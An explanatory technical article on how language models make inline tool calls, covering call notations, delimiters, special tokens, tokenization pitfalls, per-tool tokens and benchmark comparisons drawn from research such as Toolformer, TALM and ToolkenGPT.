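# Inline Tool Calls: How Language Models Call External Tools from Within Their Own Text

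## What an inline tool call is

An inline tool call is text in a language model's output that names an external tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, and gives the tool's arguments in a form that software can execute. "Inline" means the model writes the call in the same stream as its ordinary text. Software around the model detects the call, runs the tool and inserts the result into the stream, and the model then continues writing. Chat assistants that search the web and coding agents that edit files and run tests both work this way.

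### Tokens, generation and the need for a convention

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it computes a probability for every possible next token, $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$. A program then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the result. The loop ends when the model produces a token that means "stop" or when the program stops it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model also receives a conversation as one token sequence, usually with marker tokens that show where each speaker begins and ends.

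The sequence has a maximum length, called the context window. Apart from what it learned in training, a model can use only what is in that window, so instructions, earlier conversation, tool descriptions, calls and results must all share that space. OpenAI counts the definitions of callable functions against the context limit and also bills them as input.

A language model can't issue a refund just by writing "I have issued the refund", and without a source it can only guess today's temperature. *TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022) pointed out that making models larger would not give them access to short-lived, changing or private data, or the ability to use services that alter something. Early models were also bad at arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reported that models of the GPT-3 family often miscalculated, and that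 errors were less frequent in larger models but still common. Later models calculate far better, but training can't give them data that don't exist yet, such as tomorrow's weather.

The program controls the loop and assembles the sequence, so it can add its own tokens between any two tokens, and the model will condition on them just as it does on tokens it generated. To call a tool this way, the model has to produce a recognisable pattern when a tool would help, and the software has to act only on that pattern. Anthropic's *How tool use works* calls this arrangement a contract, under which "the model never runs anything on its own".

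### One call from start to finish

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, printed an example short enough to follow character by character. Toolformer is a language model of 6.7 billion parameters that they trained to insert calls into running text. One of its outputs is a sentence about a test with 1,400 participants, which ends:

```
400 (or [Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29] 29%) passed the test.
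```

The model generates ordinary text as far as the word "or", which should be followed by a percentage. Instead of guessing the percentage, the model writes an opening square bracket, the delimiter that begins a call. Starting a call here, rather than continuing without one, is the trigger decision. The model then writes the tool's name, `Calculator`, its input, `400 / 1400`, in parentheses, and an arrow.

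The arrow is the software's cue. It halts generation, reads the name and the input, and has the calculator do the division. The exact answer is 0.2857…, but Toolformer's calculator always rounds to two decimal places, so it returns 0.29. The software appends `0.29` and the closing bracket to the sequence and restarts the loop. With those characters in its context, the model writes `29%) passed the test.`

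Apart from spaces, the software inserted five characters, `0.29]`, and the model wrote the rest. The inserted tokens are the result span. The mechanism would be the same if a user had supplied the opening words as a prompt.

The calculator only divided and rounded. The model chose which two numbers to divide and in which order, and it turned 0.29 into 29%. The span made "29%" a much more likely continuation but did not force the model to use the result. The true share is 28.57%, but because the calculator rounded its result to 0.29, the model could not have got a percentage accurate to one decimal place from this tool.

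The finished string doesn't show which characters came from the software and which came from the model. If the software had not stopped generation at the arrow, the model would have written a plausible number and a closing bracket itself, and the output would have looked just as well-founded.

### The same call as an API object

A developer who uses a commercial model through its API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another, does not see such a string. In the five-step exchange OpenAI describes, the application sends a prompt with a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs the corresponding code, sends the output back in a second request, and receives either a final answer or more calls. The call arrives as an object with the tool's name, arguments in JSON (a common text format for structured data), and an identifier that links the result to the call.

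That object normally starts life as inline text. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this easy to see. In an example from Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a user asks for the temperature in Paris, and a model called Hermes 2 Pro generates an opening tag, a line of JSON and a closing tag. The developer's code converts the JSON into an entry in a list named `tool_calls`, runs the function, and adds the answer to the conversation as a message from a "tool". Hugging Face's stand-in function always returns 22. Laid next to Toolformer's sentence, the stages line up:

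| Stage | Schick and colleagues | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Model opens the call | `[` | an opening tool-call tag |
| Model names the tool and its input | `Calculator(400 / 1400)` | `{"arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}, "name": "get_current_temperature"}` |
| Model hands over | `→` | a closing tag and an end-of-turn marker |
| Software inserts the result | `0.29]` | a tool message containing `22` |
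| Model continues | `29%) passed the test.` | `The temperature in Paris, France right now is 22°C.` |

One visible difference is that Toolformer's call interrupts a sentence, while the chat model's call ends its turn and the answer comes in a new turn. In both cases, the model generates tokens, stops, and resumes after tokens it did not generate have been added to its context.

Converting between text and objects depends on a few pieces of software. One is the chat template, a set of rules that turns a conversation, its tool definitions and past calls into the single token sequence that the model reads. Models built on the same base model can need different templates. Hugging Face shows two chat models built on Mistral-7B that expect different markers around a user's message, and warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse.

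The parser does the reverse, finding calls in the raw output and turning them into structured objects. vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the manual for a widely used program that serves open models, lists more than twenty parsers because the format of a call differs between model families. When a developer leaves the choice of calling a tool to the model, vLLM generates text without constraints and extracts any calls afterwards, so their arguments can be malformed.

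The harness is all the software around the model. It renders prompts, parses calls, runs tools and returns results. Its parts can run in different places. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which Anthropic runs on its own machines before returning a single response.

The evidence for closed models is less direct, because their APIs return the parsed object and withhold the raw stream, but it supports the same conclusion. OpenAI states that it injects function definitions into the system message, the instructions at the start of the conversation, in a syntax it trained the model on. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's API also builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions. Anthropic's *implement tool use* includes a template for this prompt, which states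 that the model's output need not be valid XML and that regular expressions (patterns for matching text) will parse it.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models offer another clue, because OpenAI designed their text format to mimic its Responses API, the interface through which developers call its commercial models. Hugging Face's *Response Parsing* shows a raw gpt-oss output beside the object extracted from it. In the raw text, the model first reasons about the question, then opens a message addressed to `functions.get_current_weather` whose body is `{"location":"San Francisco, CA"}`. A few regular expressions are enough to sort this text into a "thinking" field and a "tool_calls" field.

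Inline and structured calling differ more in presentation than in mechanism. However, during generation, some APIs can block any token that would violate a tool's schema, the machine-readable description of its arguments. This makes a structured call more reliable than free text, though the constraint still acts on the same stream of tokens.

A few systems generate tool calls outside the main text stream. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes a speech model that generates its calls in a separate channel, parallel to the text of its spoken reply, so that the software can play a stock acknowledgement while the tool runs. The call is still a run of tokens between reserved start and end markers.

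### Origins

In *Tool Use and Function Calling*, Lambert traces the wider idea to about 2015 and Neural Programmer-Interpreters, a neural network that learned to represent and execute programs. A clear example of the inline form is the 2021 work of Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI on school mathematics. They took 8,500 word problems with written solutions and used hand-written rules and a fine-tuned model to add annotations such as `<<4*2=8>>`. In training, the model learned to predict the annotations like any other text. At test time, whenever the model wrote a well-formed annotation as far as the equals sign, a calculator overwrote the tokens that followed. If the expression failed to evaluate, the program skipped the calculator and let the model fill in the number. Any inline scheme carries the same risk that a tool call fails unnoticed and the model supplies the result itself.

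In January 2022, *LaMDA* extended the toolset to three tools, giving a dialogue model of up to 137 billion parameters access to a search system, a translator and a calculator. To teach the model, Google collected conversations annotated with search queries and their results.

In May of that year, TALM gave the method a general text interface. The model wrote the tool's name and input, followed by the delimiter `|result`. The software then called the tool, appended its output and let the model continue generating. In Parisi and colleagues' weather example, the model writes `region=NYC`, the software returns a high of 20°C among other figures, and the model uses that temperature to answer the user's question.

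Tool Augmented Language Models (TALMs) needed few demonstrations to start. The model practised on tasks with known answers, and each tool use that led to a correct answer was added to the training data for the next round. On a question-answering benchmark, a TALM with 220 million parameters, started from 150 demonstrations, beat a 3-billion-parameter model without tools. The comparison somewhat overstates the tool's benefit, because the search index consisted of the passages that contained the benchmark's answers.

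In October 2022, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues) used prompting alone to get a model to make calls such as `search[entity]`, with written reasoning between calls. In 2023, *Toolformer* had a model annotate its own training text with calls, which removed most of the human labelling.

Commercial APIs adopted the idea within months. OpenAI introduced function calling in June 2023. Developers described tools in JSON schemas, and the model returned its calls as JSON. The same day, Willison wrote in *function calling* that this was "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". Anthropic's first version was closer to the research prototypes, since developers described their functions in the prompt itself, using a format preserved in Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*.

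### The decisions a builder faces

The order of the choices matters, because each one narrows the next.

1. What notation should the call use? Bracketed text, JSON, XML and program code are all in service. Anyone who starts from an existing model inherits the notation of its training and does best to match it.
2. What marks the start and end of a call? Toolformer used ordinary characters, which spared it any change to the model's vocabulary but which also turn up in normal prose. Special tokens, vocabulary entries reserved for structure, avoid that clash.
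3. When does the software pause generation, how does it run the tool, and in what form does the result enter the context?
4. How does the model come to produce calls at all? The options are to show it examples in the prompt, to constrain its output during generation, or to train it.
5. How will the builder know that it works? A test has to cover calls that the model should have made and did not, as well as wrong tools, wrong arguments and answers that change from one attempt to the next.
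6. When a call fails, where did it fail? The model may never have written it, the parser may have missed it, or a perfectly formed call may have asked the wrong question.

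## Choosing a notation for the call

A builder can choose any notation when training a model or when prompting one that has had no tool training. With a commercial API, a developer still decides what goes inside an argument, which can be a single word or an entire program.

### One request in five notations

Suppose a model needs the weather in Beijing on 5 December 2026, in degrees Celsius. Bracketed text in Toolformer's style, minus the arrow that hands over to the software, is the shortest way to write the full request:

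```
[get_weather(Beijing, 2026-12-05, celsius)]
```

JSON names every argument and puts quotation marks around names and text values:

```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Beijing", "date": "2026-12-05", "unit": "celsius"}}
```

XML-style tags open and close each argument by name:

```
<get_weather>
<city>Beijing</city>
<date>2026-12-05</date>
<unit>celsius</unit>
</get_weather>
```

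Python uses an ordinary function call:

```
get_weather(city="Beijing", date="2026-12-05", unit="celsius")
```

Plain-language yes/no lines give a verdict on every available tool:

```
Weather – YES
Restaurant search – NO
Talk to a human – NO
```

The yes/no version only selects tools. It omits the city, the date and the unit, so the software has to find these arguments some other way.

| Notation | Characters | What needs escaping in a value | Nesting and chaining | Familiarity from training text |
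|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracketed text | 43 | Commas and closing brackets, since no quotation marks protect the values | Possible only if the parser keeps count of brackets | Looks like a function call, but each system has its own variant |
| JSON | 98 | Double quotes, backslashes, line breaks | Arguments can hold lists and objects; a call can't use another call's result | High, from web data and from tool training |
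| XML-style tags | 94 | `<` and `&` in strict XML; only the closing tag if the parser merely searches for it | Tags nest; a call can't use another call's result | High, from web pages |
| Python | 62 | Quotes, backslashes and line breaks inside strings | Calls nest, and variables, loops and conditions link them | High, from public code |
| Yes/no lines | 13, plus a line for every other tool | Nothing, but tool names must match | Selects several tools at once; no chaining | High, as ordinary prose |

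Characters are only a rough guide to tokens, since a tokenizer can merge common runs of punctuation into one token.

Escaping hardly matters for a city name. It matters a great deal when the argument is itself a program. Here is a two-line script as a JSON argument:

```
{"code": "for city in [\"Beijing\", \"Shanghai\"]:\n    print(city)"}
```

To pass a script inside JSON, the model has to put a backslash before each quotation mark and write each line break as `\n`. One mistake makes either the JSON or the script invalid. For such cases, OpenAI offers "custom tools", which accept an arbitrary string with no JSON around it. The string has no named fields for a schema to check, but the developer can attach a grammar that restricts what the model may write.

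### Where the tokens go

A hundred-character call rarely makes up most of the text that tool use adds. The model also has to read the definition of every available tool, and those definitions can use a different notation from the calls.

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), the technical report on a family of six open models, describes a chat template built on that separation. The developers wrote tool definitions in JSON, XML and Markdown, and calls in JSON, XML and a typed form of XML, then mixed all nine combinations during training. XML and Markdown were each used for 40% of the definitions, and XML was used for half of the calls. The developers hoped this variety would teach the model to understand tools instead of memorising one syntax.

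Across 771,000 training samples with tools, tool definitions took 18.5% fewer tokens in Markdown than in JSON, and 15.2% fewer in XML. Definitions of small tools shrank by up to about 48%, because punctuation makes up more of their length, while definitions of over 1,000 tokens shrank by only about 7%. The team chose Markdown as the default for definitions because of these counts, which do not include tokens in the calls.

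The saving took extra engineering work. JSON definitions can refer to a shared block instead of repeating it, and early versions of the compact template left out the shared content. In one airline-booking tool, the template omitted the shared definition for the `passenger` argument, so the model sometimes wrote `date_of_birth` where the tool required `dob`, and the call failed. In one evaluation run, fixing the bug raised single-turn accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which compares a model's calls with reference answers, from 74.65% to 76.98% across six combinations of definition and call format. Without the diagnosis, the 2.3-point difference could easily have been blamed on Markdown.

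Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, tested two notations designed to save more tokens. TOON drops most quotation marks and braces, shows structure by indentation, and turns a list of similar objects into a table with one header row. TRON defines each repeated structure once and then writes compact instances of it, such as `A(2,"Ridge Overlook",9.2)`. Kutschka and Geiger ran four tool-use benchmarks on four open-weight models, and tested one of the models both with and without its reasoning mode. They explained the notations in the prompt, with worked examples, and did not fine-tune the models.

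In the first experiment, only tool definitions and results used the new notation, and the models still wrote their calls in JSON. Averaged over the four benchmarks, TOON cut total tokens by 2–18% and TRON by 0–27%, depending on the model. The 27% saving was for Qwen3-32B with reasoning off, which also had TRON's largest average loss of accuracy, 14 percentage points. Much of that saving came from BFCL, where the model used 60.4% fewer tokens but its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 49.6%.

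TRON did better where tasks offered many similar tools. On one such benchmark it saved roughly 10% of tokens for every model, and Mistral-Small-24B gained 17 points of accuracy. On BFCL tasks with only a few tools, the header that defines the structures often used more tokens than it saved, raising the total by up to 21%. Kutschka and Geiger call TRON a defensible drop-in replacement for JSON when a workload has many similar tools. Results varied between models, so a builder would still want to measure its effect first.

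In the second experiment the models also had to write their calls in the new notation, and the results were much worse. On BFCL tasks that need several calls at once, accuracy fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and notation. In multi-step tasks, a call that the parser rejected triggered another round of reasoning, which used up the tokens the notation had saved. On one multi-step benchmark, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on used 41% more tokens with TOON than with JSON, and its pass rate dropped from 5.7% to 1.1%. The models seemed to default to a familiar format. In pilot runs, they reverted to JSON despite the instructions when a TOON block had to follow a plain-text label.

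These were mid-sized models, with 17 to 32 billion parameters active per token, and none was a frontier system. A larger model might do better, and training on TOON or TRON calls might remove the problem. For a model without that training, compact notation is risky in the input and a poor choice for calls.

### JSON against tags, before and after training

Base models, which have learned only to continue text, show which notations come easily before any training in tool use. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, gave two of them 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs to fix. For each task they started the model off with three steps from another model's attempt, then let it continue, and they repeated this three times per notation. The average success rates were:

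| Notation | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5-Base |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33% | 14.67% |
| Markdown | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| XML | 27.00% | 38.00% |
| Markdown with XML | 33.00% | 42.00% |

In the winning format, the model reasons in free text under a Markdown heading and writes an unescaped shell command between two tags. The software adds the command's output between another pair of tags.

These gaps are large, but they don't isolate the effect of call syntax. The notation covered the entire working record, so the JSON condition also forced reasoning and program output into a rigid structure. A fairer test would keep the reasoning in free text and change only the command. Still, the results are a reason to avoid wrapping everything in JSON when working with a base model.

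After training, JSON can score higher than other notations. *TIER* (2026), a study of reward design for multi-step tool use, compared JSON, XML and direct generation, which produces calls without an intermediate structured form, on an earlier version of BFCL. JSON scored 68.92% overall and XML 66.06%. Most of that lead came from multi-turn conversations, where JSON scored 39.12% and XML 31.37%; on single-turn calls the two were within about a point. Direct generation nearly matched JSON in multi-turn conversations, at 39.00%, but it made far more syntax errors and scored 68.02% against JSON's 85.94% on one set of single-turn tasks.

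A weaker model can lose accuracy when it has to answer in a structured format, and using tags does not prevent this either. On hard mathematics problems, *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) measured the same 28-point drop for GPT-4o-mini with JSON and with XML.

### Yes/no lines and the case against structure

If structured output lowers accuracy, a builder could try dropping the structure. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) replaces JSON calls with the yes/no lines shown above. A selector model first writes out its reasoning, then lists every tool with YES or NO, and a simple text search finds the ones marked YES. After those tools run, a separate step generates the reply.

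Johnson and colleagues compared this method with each provider's built-in tool calling on ten models. They wrote 16 user messages for a customer-service bot and 16 for a mental-health bot, and ran each message five times with each of two versions of the prompt, for a total of 6,400 trials. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. Average accuracy was 69.1% with built-in tool calling and 87.5% with this method, which was more accurate on every model.

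The improvement was uneven. GPT-5 went from 85.9% to 92.2%, while Kimi K2 went from about 40% to 90% and Llama 4 Scout from 38% to 72%. The last two account for nearly half of the average gain. A baseline of around 40% on a task with seven or eight tools suggests that these two models, or the service that hosted them, handled built-in calling badly, so their gains are weak evidence against JSON in general.

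The experiment also changed several things at once. Tool selection moved into its own step, so the model no longer had to choose tools and reply to the user in the same response. The prompt asked the model to think first, then decide on every tool by name, a checklist that would plausibly help when a message needs two or three tools. Johnson and colleagues list the separate step and the checklist, along with the lighter format, as possible causes of the 18.4-point gain. The experiment had no control that kept the separate step, the thinking and the checklist but put the decisions in JSON, such as `{"weather": true, "restaurant_search": false}`. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the notation.

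The tools also took no arguments, so the trials left out most of what makes a call hard to write. The 6,400 trials used only 32 distinct messages, so they measure consistency on those messages better than they measure performance across the range of requests a deployed system would receive.

Token use fell by 31.4% overall, from 1,319 to 905 per trial, but part of the drop came from the baseline describing the tools twice, once in the system prompt and once in the function definitions. Output rose by 37.9% because the model writes a checklist line for every tool, even those it doesn't need. This adds little text with eight tools, but with several hundred the checklist would be longer than most answers.

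### Code as the call

A JSON call cannot refer to the result of another call. To find the warmer of two cities, the model requests both forecasts, waits for the results to enter its context, and compares them itself. In Python, it can write the whole procedure at once:

```
def high(city):
    return get_weather(city=city, date="2026-12-05", unit="celsius")["high"]

print(max(["Beijing", "Shanghai"], key=high))
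```

Only the printed name returns to the model. The software needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or hostile code can do little harm.

The idea drew wide attention with *CodeAct* in 2024. According to the summary of that work in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), code raised success by up to 20% on tasks with several tools and cut the number of turns by up to 30%. Patel and colleagues repeated the comparison on 309 BFCL tasks with 14 newer models, released between November 2024 and July 2026. Of the 14 models, 11 did at least as well with code as with JSON, but the average over all 14 was slightly higher with JSON, at 78.6% compared with 77.0%.

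The discrepancy comes from three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, which lost about 20 to 27 points with code because they wrote `\n` in their scripts where Python needed an actual line break. Without them, the averages are 82.3% for code and 78.0% for JSON. Each script was passed as a quoted string inside a command, so this is probably the escaping problem again, with the model escaping once too often. Patel and colleagues had told the models to use real line breaks, and they treat the failure as a gap in capability that newer generations have closed. But GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, failed even though GPT-5-nano, from August 2025, had handled line breaks correctly.

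Code has its clearest advantage when a task needs many similar calls. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 issued every required call up to 70 at once, began to drop calls at 72, and scored zero at 100. With a script, it managed all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol also managed 100 in JSON, so the limit depends on the model rather than the notation. Below about 26 calls, code used more tokens than JSON because it needed longer instructions, but at 48 calls, code used 3,535 tokens and JSON used 5,097.

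Patel and colleagues also report an advantage of 18.8 points for code on chains of 12 or more dependent calls, but the setup weakens that finding. Their tools were dummies that returned the arguments they were given, so no script had to use a real tool's answer. For example, when a task required a circle's circumference and then the perimeter of a square with sides of that length, the model's script computed the circumference itself and passed the number on.

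In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested this in a simulated office with 42 tools for billing, logs, calendars and similar jobs, and checked success by inspecting the state of the system afterwards. He fixed his hypotheses and analysis before running 119 test tasks on three open models. In the first pair of columns, the model either makes JSON calls with every tool definition in the prompt or writes scripts and searches for the tools it needs. In the second pair, a small separate model has already picked a few tools for both notations. Each cell gives the success rate and the tokens per task.

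| Model | JSON, all tools | Code, with search | JSON, preselected tools | Code, preselected tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7%; 26,602 | 99.2%; 4,362 | 82.4%; 15,099 | 98.3%; 5,703 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6%; 16,779 | 89.1%; 5,112 | 86.6%; 10,439 | 93.3%; 3,921 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1%; 74,608 | 55.5%; 7,553 | 56.3%; 35,547 | 67.2%; 9,867 |

The first pair favors code, because search also means the model doesn't have to read 42 definitions. The second pair is closer to a test of notation, although the code version could fall back on JSON when a script failed. Code still succeeded more often and used roughly a third as many tokens. However, the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, and when Rai accounted for that, code's advantage with preselected tools remained statistically clear only for Qwen.

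A model that calls tools one at a time can look at a result before using it, but a model that writes a script has to know the result's structure in advance. The weather script above, for example, works only if the result has a field called `high`. Rai had added a short description of each tool's return value to its definition. When he removed the descriptions, Gemma's success rate with code and search fell from 89.1% to 66.4% and Nemotron's from 55.5% to 16.0%, both well below what they achieved with plain JSON. Qwen's success rate barely changed.

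Switching to code matters less for coding agents, which already have a command line. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) restricted Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to a single tool that runs Python and shell commands. Success rates changed by less than three percentage points. On computation tasks, Claude Code's costs fell by 24.6% relative to its cheapest alternative. On bug fixes, Codex's costs fell by 19.9%, while Claude Code's rose by 14.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Code wrote more when it had to make every file edit with a script, and its extra cost came mostly from tasks it failed to solve.

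Outside tool use, the choice between code and JSON can make little difference to accuracy. *LitXBench* (2026) tested six models on extracting experiments from scientific papers, and the output format changed their accuracy scores by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But all six needed fewer attempts with code. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.2 attempts with code and 3.6 with JSON.

### Matching the notation to the setting

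If a model has been trained to call tools, the notation it was trained on is the safe default. A builder who wants to save tokens should shorten the tool definitions and results before changing the calls, and should check that each shortened definition still includes every argument, type and permitted value.

JSON suits ordinary services that take a few short, typed arguments, especially when the model should see one result before choosing the next step. For example, when the call issues a refund or sends an email, the software can check every field against a schema before doing anything irreversible. Tags or free-text arguments are better for long passages, file contents and programs, where JSON would require constant escaping. For a base model, it is also better to start with tags and leave the reasoning as plain text.

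Python is worth running a sandbox for when a task involves loops, dozens of calls, or large results of which the model needs only a part. The model must write reliable code, and the tools must have documented return values. For two or three independent lookups, JSON is simpler and often uses fewer resources.

Bracketed text makes sense mainly for a model trained to call simple tools in mid-sentence, such as a calculator that takes one expression or a search engine that takes one query. This short notation becomes ambiguous when a tool has several optional arguments. For example, a parser that splits on commas would read "Beijing, China" as two values.

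Yes/no lines fit a short, fixed list of actions without arguments, such as handing a customer over to a person. They also work with models that lack suitable built-in tool calling. DeepSeek R1 had none when Johnson and colleagues tested it, and it chose the right tools in 94.1% of trials.

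## Marking where a call starts and ends

Before software can run a call, it has to find where the call begins and ends. The notation alone isn't enough to identify a real call, because a model might write the same line of JSON as an example in a tutorial. A developer can mark real calls with ordinary characters, special tokens reserved for the purpose, or a separate token for each tool.

### Ordinary characters

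Toolformer marks calls with brackets and an arrow, which its starting model, GPT-J, could already write, although Schick and colleagues describe the format as if it had special tokens. A builder who can prompt a model but not train it can only use ordinary characters.

A stray bracket in normal text does no harm in Toolformer, because the software pauses only at the arrow. But a phrase such as "Paris → Lyon" would halt generation with no call to run, unless the software first checks for an open bracket and a known tool name before the arrow. For one comparison, Schick and colleagues disabled tool calls by setting the probability of the opening delimiter to zero. Because that delimiter was a plain bracket, this would also have stopped the model from writing " [" for any other reason.

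A rarer string, such as TALM's `|result`, makes accidental calls less likely, but they can still happen, for example when a user asks the model to explain its own tool format.

### How a tokenizer splits and merges a delimiter

Many language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces of text that often occur together. The merges follow frequency, so they can cut across a delimiter. Suppose a builder picks `[CALL]` as the opening delimiter. A tokenizer might divide it in these ways, with `␣` standing for a space:

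| Where the delimiter appears | Tokens |
|---|---|
| At the start of a line | `[`, `CALL`, `]` |
| After a space | `␣[`, `CALL`, `]` |
| Before an opening parenthesis | `[`, `CALL`, `](` |

In the last row, the closing bracket and the parenthesis after it form a single token. The pair is common in web text because Markdown links contain it. Software that looks only for the three tokens in the first row will miss the other two cases. Searching the decoded text finds all three, but in the last case the software can't stop exactly at the bracket, because the same token also contains the parenthesis.

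A model can also split text into tokens differently than the tokenizer would. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives an example in which a model generates "HAVING" as `H` and `AVING`, but the tokenizer later encodes it as `HAV` and `ING`. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* explains that several token sequences can decode to the same string, so decoding a sequence and encoding it again may not return the original.

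Tool calls are especially likely to end up as different tokens from the ones the model generated. The parser turns a call into an object, and the chat template later writes the object back as text, perhaps with different spacing. Some parsers also repair faulty JSON. The change matters most in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the probabilities of the exact tokens that the model generated. If those tokens have changed, training adjusts the wrong probabilities, and the model never learns to avoid the errors that the parser repaired. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the original token IDs, the numbers that identify vocabulary entries, alongside the text.

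### Reserved tokens

A special token is a single vocabulary entry that the tokenizer neither splits nor merges with its neighbours. Mistral calls these entries control tokens and says they make encoding more efficient, mark boundaries clearly and improve security. They take up little of the vocabulary. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the gpt-oss tokenizer extends an earlier one with tokens for a chat format called Harmony, and has 201,088 entries in all. The main drawback of special tokens is that a model has to be trained on new ones before it can interpret them.

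A Harmony message has a header and a body, and special tokens separate the parts. Modal, a cloud-computing company, lists what each token does. In a call to a weather tool, the pieces come in this order:

| Piece | Kind | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | Special token | Opens a message |
| `assistant` | Text | Names the writer |
| Channel marker | Special token | Announces the channel |
| `commentary` | Text | Names the channel used for tool calls |
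| `to=functions.get_weather` | Text | Names the recipient, here a tool |
| Constrain marker | Special token | Announces the type of the arguments |
| `json` | Text | Names that type |
| Message marker | Special token | Ends the header and begins the body |
| `{"city": "Beijing"}` | Text | Gives the arguments |
| Call marker | Special token | Ends the message and hands over to the software |

Other messages close with an end marker, and a return marker closes the final answer. The software runs a tool or finishes depending on the last token. Harmony has two more channels, `analysis` for the model's reasoning and `final` for text meant for the user. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) presents a harness that works directly on this layout. It reads the tool's name from the recipient field, parses the JSON, and ends the task when a message arrives on the `final` channel.

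Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, uses a layout built around a group of calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reproduces parts of the raw sequence, which runs as follows for the same request:

| Piece | Kind | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Section-begin marker | Special token | Opens a group of calls |
| Call-begin marker | Special token | Opens one call |
| `functions.get_weather:0` | Text | Gives the tool's name and the call's number |
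| Argument-begin marker | Special token | Separates the name from the arguments |
| `{"city": "Beijing"}` | Text | Gives the arguments |
| Call-end marker | Special token | Closes the call |
| Section-end marker | Special token | Closes the group |

To make a second call, the model repeats the five middle pieces before closing the group. In Harmony, each call needs its own message because a message has only one recipient. Both formats write the tool's name and arguments as ordinary text, so a developer can add a tool without changing the vocabulary.

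Special tokens can also replace much of the notation. In *SimpleTool*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2026) added 17 of them: opening and closing markers for a text reply, for the function's name and for each of six arguments, plus one token for an empty slot. The model no longer has to write braces, colons or parameter names. It also generates the name and all the arguments in parallel, so the longest one determines the waiting time. On a benchmark of smartphone commands, an ordinary model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote about 40 tokens per call and took a median of 110 milliseconds, while the SimpleTool version wrote about 8 and took 51. But the model generates each argument without access to the others, which is a problem if, say, a line number depends on which file it picks. Shi and colleagues suggest putting such arguments in the same slot.

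### Checking IDs instead of strings

In decoded text, a special token can look the same as ordinary tokens that spell out its name. If a user asks gpt-oss to explain Harmony, for example, the model may spell out the start marker in several ordinary tokens. A program that searches the text could then wrongly detect the start of a new message. Checking token IDs avoids this error because only the real start token has the ID 200006.

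vLLM's parser for Harmony works from token IDs for this kind of output. A user's error report, *HarmonyError*, shows how strict the check is: the parser stopped because it received token 200002 where a message should have started with 200006. Checking IDs can save time as well. Shi and colleagues found that generation stops as soon as the model produces a listed ID, whereas string matching reacts one step later.

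A builder can't tell from a delimiter's appearance whether it is a dedicated token or ordinary text, and has to check the tokenizer. The opening tool-call tag in Qwen's models, for example, looks like ordinary XML but is a single token, number 151657. Software must never encode untrusted text, such as a user's message or a web page, as special tokens, even if the text exactly matches one.

### One token per tool

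ToolkenGPT (2023) went further and gave each tool its own token, called a "toolken". The model decides at each step between all the words it knows and all the tools it has, so a single prediction settles both whether to call a tool and which one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Initialization Token Learning for Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, set out the mechanism. A language model summarises the text so far in a vector $h$, its hidden state. Every token has a vector of the same length, its embedding, and the model scores a token by multiplying the two. ToolkenGPT stacks the tool embeddings $W_\tau$ under the word embeddings $W_v$:

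$$P(t_i \mid t_{<i}) = \mathrm{softmax}([W_v; W_\tau]\, h_{i-1})$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. During training, only $W_\tau$ changes. For the sentence "there are 100 dollars", where an addition tool should supply the number, the training target replaces the digit "1" with the token for `add`. Loss masking excludes the two zeros, so the model isn't taught to predict the rest of the tool's answer.

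When the model produces a toolken, the software pauses generation and shows the model examples of that tool in use. The model writes the arguments, and the software runs the tool and inserts the result into the sentence. The prompt doesn't need to describe every tool, and training takes little compute. With 234 tools and a model that uses 4,096 numbers per embedding, ToolkenGPT learns fewer than a million numbers.

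With this design, each toolken in the vocabulary stands for a real tool, so the model can't name one that doesn't exist. A model that spells out tool names might write `get_forecast` when the tool is called `get_weather`. The model can still choose the wrong tool or write bad arguments, and the software has to block the token of any tool that is switched off.

Later systems also use dedicated tokens. *GRAFT* (2026) assigns one to each tool and trains the model to match each token with descriptions of subtasks before teaching it how tools connect. KARLA, a model trained to look up facts mid-sentence, has tokens for relations instead of tools.

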